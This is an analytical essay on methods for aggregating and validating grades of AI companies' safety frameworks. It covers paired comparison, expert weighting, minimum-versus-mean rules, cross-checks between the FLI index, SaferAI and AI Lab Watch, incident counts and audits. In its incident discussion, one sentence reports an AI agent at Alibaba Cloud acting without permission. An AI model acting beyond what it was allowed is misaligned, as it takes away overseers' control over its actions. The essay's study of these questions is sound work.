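A small panel may also be unanimous in preferring Anthropic's framework to all the others. The framework's strength then has no finite estimate, because a higher value always fits the results better. A prior makes the estimate finite, but the size of Anthropic's lead then depends partly on the prior. Paired comparison also can't show whether the top framework is adequate, unless the organiser adds a reference document that just meets the standard and has graders compare every framework with it.

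Some versions of the model also assign each grader a reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which a grader whose choices look almost random has almost no influence. On a safety panel, a member who puts oversight first could look unreliable simply because the others put thresholds first.

### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

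When schools mark essays by paired comparison, there are far too many pairs to judge them all. *Adaptive* software reduces the work by choosing pairs that look close in quality so far, since those results are the hardest to predict. But an average essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will next be compared with essays that look stronger, and may never be compared with the weaker-looking ones that could have exposed the mistake. This spreads the estimated scores too far apart, and the usual reliability formula treats some of the extra spread as real differences in quality.

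Tom Bramley showed this effect in simulations. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then looked for it in real English essays. In the adaptive study, the reported reliability was 0.97. When judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, it was 0.82. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, yet its results matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better.

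The criticism affected practice. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and that the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the developers of the original algorithm also modified it.

With nine frameworks, an organiser can avoid the problem by having graders compare all 36 pairs. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe a second widely used estimate of reliability, split-halves reliability, which is calculated by dividing the judges into two groups and correlating the two groups' scales. This estimate is easier to interpret for a safety panel, though it would be rough with five graders in each half.

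### Weighting graders by their record

All these methods except the reliability-weighted ones give graders equal influence. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with a middle estimate and a 90% range. They score well for statistical accuracy if the truth falls inside their ranges about 90% of the time, and for information if the ranges are narrow. The weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight.

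Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested this in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 such questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights on average, but their narrower ranges gave them the better combined score in 26 studies. Colson and Cooke report elsewhere that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

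Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among panel members and found that performance varied far more among the real experts than in the shuffled panels, so some experts really are better than others.

Much of the benefit doesn't require performance weights, however. Averaging experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of their performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but both combined distributions had a median close to the true figure of 200.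 A safety panel could likewise ask each grader to spread 100 percentage points over the letter grades and then average the shares for each letter, without using test questions.

Performance weights would be much harder to justify for framework grades. Nobody can look up a framework's true quality, so the organiser would have to test graders on other questions whose answers can be checked. Questions such as "Does this framework let an outside body stop a launch?" test careful reading, while ones such as "Will this company weaken a threshold within a year?" test forecasting. A grader could be excellent at both and still give too little weight to oversight. The organiser would also need around ten good questions, and Hanea and Nane already call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

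Unequal weights also reduce the effective size of the panel. If seven graders are equally able, giving one of them 70% of the weight and the others 5% each produces a result about as precise as the simple mean of two graders. Such weights are worthwhile only if the favoured grader is much better than the rest.

Organisers can estimate graders' quality without an answer key, using either the grades themselves or colleagues' feedback on the graders. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) tried both methods for conference papers. Both significantly outperformed plain averaging when papers had few reviews, and feedback on reviewers worked better than inferring their quality from the scores. But a panel that rates its members by how well they agree may give the least weight to the one person who noticed a missing safeguard.

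### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Even a perfectly fair method of combining different graders' grades doesn't determine how to combine grades across criteria. A framework might get an A for transparency, Bs for risk treatment and governance, and an F for risk thresholds because it has none. Taking the mean gives 2.5, a C+ on the Future of Life Institute's scale, while taking the minimum gives an F. The framework would also fail under any rule that requires a passing grade on risk thresholds.

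The mean is *compensatory*, meaning a high grade on one criterion can make up for a low grade on another. That makes sense if the criteria contribute separately to safety, but less so if one depends on another. For example, a company that never defines the danger level at which it will act may have no trigger for its safeguards, even if it publishes its plans openly.

The Future of Life Institute averages each company's grades across six domains. If Anthropic's grade for existential safety fell from D+ to a zero, its overall score would fall by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, and it would still have a C+ and lead the table. If the overall grade were the lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would have a D, and the other six companies would have an F. These are the companies' grades for existential safety. No company has a lower grade in any other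 domain, so the other five domains would not affect the result.

The minimum is also unfair to companies with consistent but uncertain grades, because it selects the domain where panel error lowered the grade most. If a company deserves 2.0 in all six domains and each mean has an independent standard error of 0.3, its lowest score will average about 1.6. Requiring a pass in every domain has the same problem. With the pass mark at 1.7, where a C- begins, the same company would pass any one domain 84% of the time but all six only 35% of the time.

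Required passes therefore work best for a few indispensable criteria, with clear evidence for each. An organiser could require a framework to state thresholds and name who can halt a launch, and then rank those that pass by their mean grades. Where possible, the requirement should be something graders can check in the text, so that a framework doesn't fail because of one severe grader.

The result also depends on whether grades are averaged across graders before or after taking the minimum across criteria. If one grader gives a framework an A for thresholds and an F for oversight, and another does the reverse, averaging first gives a C on both criteria and a minimum of C. Taking each grader's minimum first gives two Fs, which shows that both graders failed the framework on one criterion, though they disagreed about which.

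Adding up criteria can also fail at the top of the scale. Judges at wine competitions scored 14 attributes on a form, and the total decided the medal. Balinski and Laraki cite criticism that the totals favoured correct wines over exceptional ones. They also report strong evidence that judges chose a medal first and then filled in points to match. At a 2006 competition with 1,247 wines, juries of about five filled in the usual form and also gave each wine a single verbal grade. A preliminary evaluation found that the majority grade separated the wines well, but recommended a longer scale because 97% of the grades fell into three of the five levels.

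### Which method fits which question

| Question | Suitable method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with the same graders for every company | Mean, recalculated under several codings; majority judgment if no coding is defensible | Rank intervals beside the places |
| Ranking, with different graders for different companies | Cumulative mixed model or many-facet Rasch model | Individual grades, overlapping graders and results under more than one prior |
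| Ranking, when letters have no shared meaning | Paired comparison of every pair, or complete sorts | Far more judgments for pairs; no adaptive pairing |
| Absolute standard | Share of graders at or above the pass mark, for each indispensable criterion | A pass mark set in advance, described well enough that graders apply it alike |
| Change over time | The same graders regrade the old and new versions together, and the organiser averages each grader's change | The old evidence sheets and unchanged labels |
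| Display of disagreement | Number of graders at each letter, with each grader's range of plausible letters | No coding; written reasons to separate factual mistakes from different priorities |

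## Comparisons between separate gradings of the same companies

Graders can agree closely and still reward the wrong things, and no method of combining their grades will correct that. One check is whether other people who graded the same companies reached similar results. For safety frameworks they mostly did, but the gradings have so much in common that their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right.

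### How closely the rankings match

The table shows the safety-framework grades that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It also shows the overall framework scores from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, and the overall scores from AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of companies' safety practices.

| Company | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
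|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | 16% | 3% |

FLI's latest grades and SaferAI's scores disagree only about Google DeepMind and Meta, which swap third and fourth place. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If $d$ is the difference between a company's two places and $n$ is the number of companies, the correlation is

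$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24}=0.9$$

Five companies are too few for even a correlation this high to show much. A rough 95% interval for it runs from 0.1 to 0.99. Five of the 120 possible orders would match FLI's at least this well, so a random ranking would do so 4% of the time. But nobody thinks the rankings are random, since most people who follow the industry could have guessed that Anthropic would finish above xAI without reading either framework.

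The result also depends on the edition of the Index. The rank correlation between FLI's grades and the same SaferAI scores is 0.87 for July 2025, 0.58 for December 2025 and 0.90 for July 2026. In December, FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as the two leaders, while SaferAI scored it below Meta.

The two organisations also graded different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while FLI's panel graded version 3.2, from April 2026, along with the company's separate compliance framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but FLI graded version 3.1. Meta published a second framework in April 2026. Of the five companies, only OpenAI and xAI had left their frameworks unchanged since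 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so comparing the updated ratings with FLI's grades would remove much of this mismatch.

A grade can go out of date quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Version 3.3 came out eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

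### Criteria and evidence in common

FLI's own panel chose its grades, but FLI's framework indicators and part of its evidence come from SaferAI. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked or misread a passage, the error could affect both organizations' results.

The organisations also share ideas about what a good framework contains. For example, both give Anthropic credit for having an executive risk officer, and FLI recommends that Google DeepMind appoint one. If such officers turn out to make little difference at AI companies, both gradings have overrated Anthropic for the same reason.

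Suppose two equally good gradings agree only because both reflect the quality of the frameworks. The correlation between them is then the product of each one's correlation with quality, so if they correlate at 0.9, each correlates with quality at about 0.95. If only half of the variation they share comes from quality, and the other half comes from shared opinions and mistakes, the same correlation of 0.9 would mean that each correlates with quality at only √0.45, or about 0.67.

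FLI's panel and SaferAI are also linked through *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), whose 29 authors include Robert Trager, who joined the panel in 2026, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray. In such a small field, that is a weak tie. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panellists are known for their concern about advanced AI, which may matter more. A panel with different views might give higher grades throughout, or might care less about pause commitments and rank the companies differently.

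AI Lab Watch looks like a more independent check, but it has no category for the text of a safety framework. Its order still has a rank correlation of 0.9 with FLI's framework grades, the same as SaferAI's. FLI's governance grades also put the five companies in exactly the same order as its framework grades. The framework grades may therefore partly reflect reviewers' general opinion of each company. Alternatively, companies with better frameworks may really be better governed and do more testing. Five companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

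### Google DeepMind and Meta

AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments in frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considers safety research and model evaluations. Meta's framework had more detailed commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

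AI Lab Watch's published weights support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 28 points on both risk assessment (weighted 27%) and safety research (weighted 14%), neither of which is about what the framework says. Together these categories account for 7.6 + 3.9 = 11.5 points of its overall lead, or about 70%.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind depends on how it weights its four dimensions. Meta scores higher on three of them, but Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would rank narrowly ahead.

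Stelling and colleagues also say that FLI rates Google DeepMind above Meta because its Index covers more than frameworks. That explains the July 2025 ratings, when both companies had a D+ for frameworks and Google DeepMind's overall lead came from other domains. But in December Google DeepMind's framework grade was a full letter higher than Meta's, so the two grading organisations then disagreed about the frameworks themselves.

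Separate gradings disagree even more about companies' absolute scores than about their rankings, and a rank correlation doesn't measure that disagreement. In an early assessment, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies* gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. It compared companies' policies with the UK government's list of best practices, and Anthropic did well on one part because it was the only company that had published a scaling policy. SaferAI compared frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation, and gave Anthropic 34% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both assessments could be reasonable, but a regulator can't use the percentages from either to set a pass mark without first deciding which standard companies should meet.

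### Four things a grade can reflect

Suppose a company promises not to release a model if outside testers find that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A grader could judge how much the company has promised, or how clearly, since "help" might mean anything from a reading list to step-by-step instructions. The grader could also judge whether the company kept its promise, or whether keeping it would reduce the risk, which it won't do if the testers miss the danger.

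A company's conduct can differ from its written framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish such results. xAI's draft framework also had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version, released the following month, left the thresholds out. Someone who grades only the final document will mark xAI down for vagueness but won't see that a model had exceeded the earlier thresholds.

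Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also separates them. The company replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a weaker one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One FLI reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, and reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. Google DeepMind also weakened its pause commitments and added new risks to its framework, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Both grade changes are small enough to be due to chance.

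A framework with weaker promises isn't necessarily worse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. On this view, the rewrite of the RSP gave up some of what Anthropic had promised for a better chance of compliance. GovAI says whether that trade is good depends on what Anthropic does next and how other companies react.

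In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on whether their public behaviour matched eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

| Grading | How much is promised | How clearly | Compliance | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes | Yes; firm wording scores higher | No | No |
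| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Yes | Yes, including whether thresholds are measurable | Not an indicator, but reviewers may consider it | Up to each reviewer |
| AI Lab Watch | Very little | No | Scores what companies do, promised or not | Indirectly, through the weights |
| Wang and colleagues | No; same eight commitments for all | No | Yes, as far as public information shows | No |

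SaferAI's 33% for OpenAI therefore doesn't conflict with the 83% from Wang and colleagues, because a company can keep most of a short list of promises while its framework leaves out much of what a careful regulator would want. The GovAI rubric covers both compliance and the effect on risk, but it is still a proposal.

Nobody has shown that high marks in the first two columns lead to lower risk. Stelling and colleagues state this link as an assumption when they suggest that copying the best existing practices could make companies substantially safer. The assumption is plausible, because a vague threshold is hard to enforce, but a test of validity needs to examine it.

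Stein-Perlman writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He still prefers publishing the numbers to leaving them out, because he thinks they convey real differences between companies.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral finished last in the 2026 Index and told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run and modify the models themselves. It argues that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

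The objection has some force for FLI's Current Harms domain, where one indicator is whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by training the model further. A developer can't do much to prevent that once it has released the weights. Whether the indicator is unfair depends on the purpose of the grade. The risk from removed safeguards is real even if releasing the weights has other benefits.

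For safety frameworks, the objection is much weaker. Mistral has an F because it hasn't published a framework, although it pledged to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A company that releases open weights can still write one. Meta's framework covers open-weight releases and requires safeguards to be tested against people who retrain the model. It is also reasonable to ask more of open-weight developers before release, since they can't recall the weights if they later discover a danger.

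Openness doesn't guarantee the scrutiny that Mistral describes either. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones in every area, but Mistral scored zero for disclosing basic information about its models, such as their size and components.

FLI's approach is practical because outsiders can compare published commitments, but they can't inspect most internal safeguards. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index is affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half now answer its survey. But FLI gives credit for answering, so a higher response rate could reflect companies' interest in the grade more than in safety.

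### Why incident counts are a poor test

Comparing companies' incident counts with their grades would reveal little about whether their safety frameworks work, because most of the incidents in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence aren't the mass-casualty events that the frameworks are meant to prevent. The evidence describes incidents at companies across the whole range of framework grades. OpenAI, with a C+, faces a lawsuit over a user's suicide. Alibaba Cloud, with a D-, had an AI agent act without permission. xAI, with a D, drew criticism over sexualised images of children generated with Grok.

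Companies also differ in how much they reveal. *New page integrity* describes AI Lab Watch's record of companies' broken promises and similar failings. In it, Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more entries partly because they talked publicly and made more commitments. He knew of no comparable entries for xAI, which rarely discussed safety, but warned readers not to conclude that xAI was trustworthy.

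Suppose each user of company H is half as likely to cause an incident as each user of company L, because H has better safeguards, but H has four times as many users and discloses 80% of its incidents, compared with L's 20%. For every incident at L, H has 4 × 0.5 = 2. Outsiders see 1.6 of H's and 0.2 of L's, so the company with the better safeguards appears to have eight times as many incidents. Differences in capability and testing distort the count further, because a more capable model can do more damage and a company that tests more will find more problems.

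Catastrophes would be a more relevant outcome, but they are too rare to help compare frameworks. If one framework leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.5%, the chances of avoiding one for five years are 95% and 97.5%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the second framework is safer.

### Audits and predictions

A compliance audit would test whether companies keep the promises they get credit for. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies that write their own rules and judge their own performance will predictably fail to follow those rules. An outside auditor with access to internal records could check whether each promise was kept.

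The auditor would have to report the number of firm promises as well as the share kept. Judged by the share alone, a company that makes five easy promises and keeps them all (100%) would rank above one that makes 40 and keeps 32 (80%). A promise that the company "may consider" pausing is almost impossible to break. Small audits would also provide little evidence of a difference between companies. If one company keeps nine of ten promises and another keeps six, the p-value for the difference is 0.30.

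SaferAI's detailed scores allow a much better test than a comparison of five companies. An auditor could check whether companies keep commitments that scored 75% more often than ones that scored 25%. With 65 criteria and twelve companies, there could be hundreds of cases. If companies are no more likely to keep the higher-scoring commitments, the scores measure little beyond good drafting.

Testing whether the measures reduce risk takes a deeper review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that says its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that the report doesn't adequately support that claim. The company with the best framework grade can therefore still make a weak safety argument, though this doesn't mean the risk is high. Stein-Perlman similarly found in *AI companies'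 eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explain why their test results show that a model is safe, particularly for biological and cyber threats. Neither review can validate the ranking, because companies near the bottom publish too little for a similar review.

Predictions would test the graders. Along with each grade, a grader could give the probability that the company will publish its evaluation results before its next major release, or that it will weaken a safety threshold within a year. If companies with a B are no more likely to publish their results than companies with a D, and no less likely to weaken a threshold, the grades are probably not measuring how a company will behave.

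The organiser should save the exact wording of every commitment at the start, because companies revise them. Anthropic (2026) makes this easier by publishing a list of safety goals with dated changes. In July 2026, for example, it dropped a plan to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal changes. It now says the public version will match the one most recently used in training. The organiser should still score a forecast about the 90-day deadline against the original wording, even though the new commitment may well be better.
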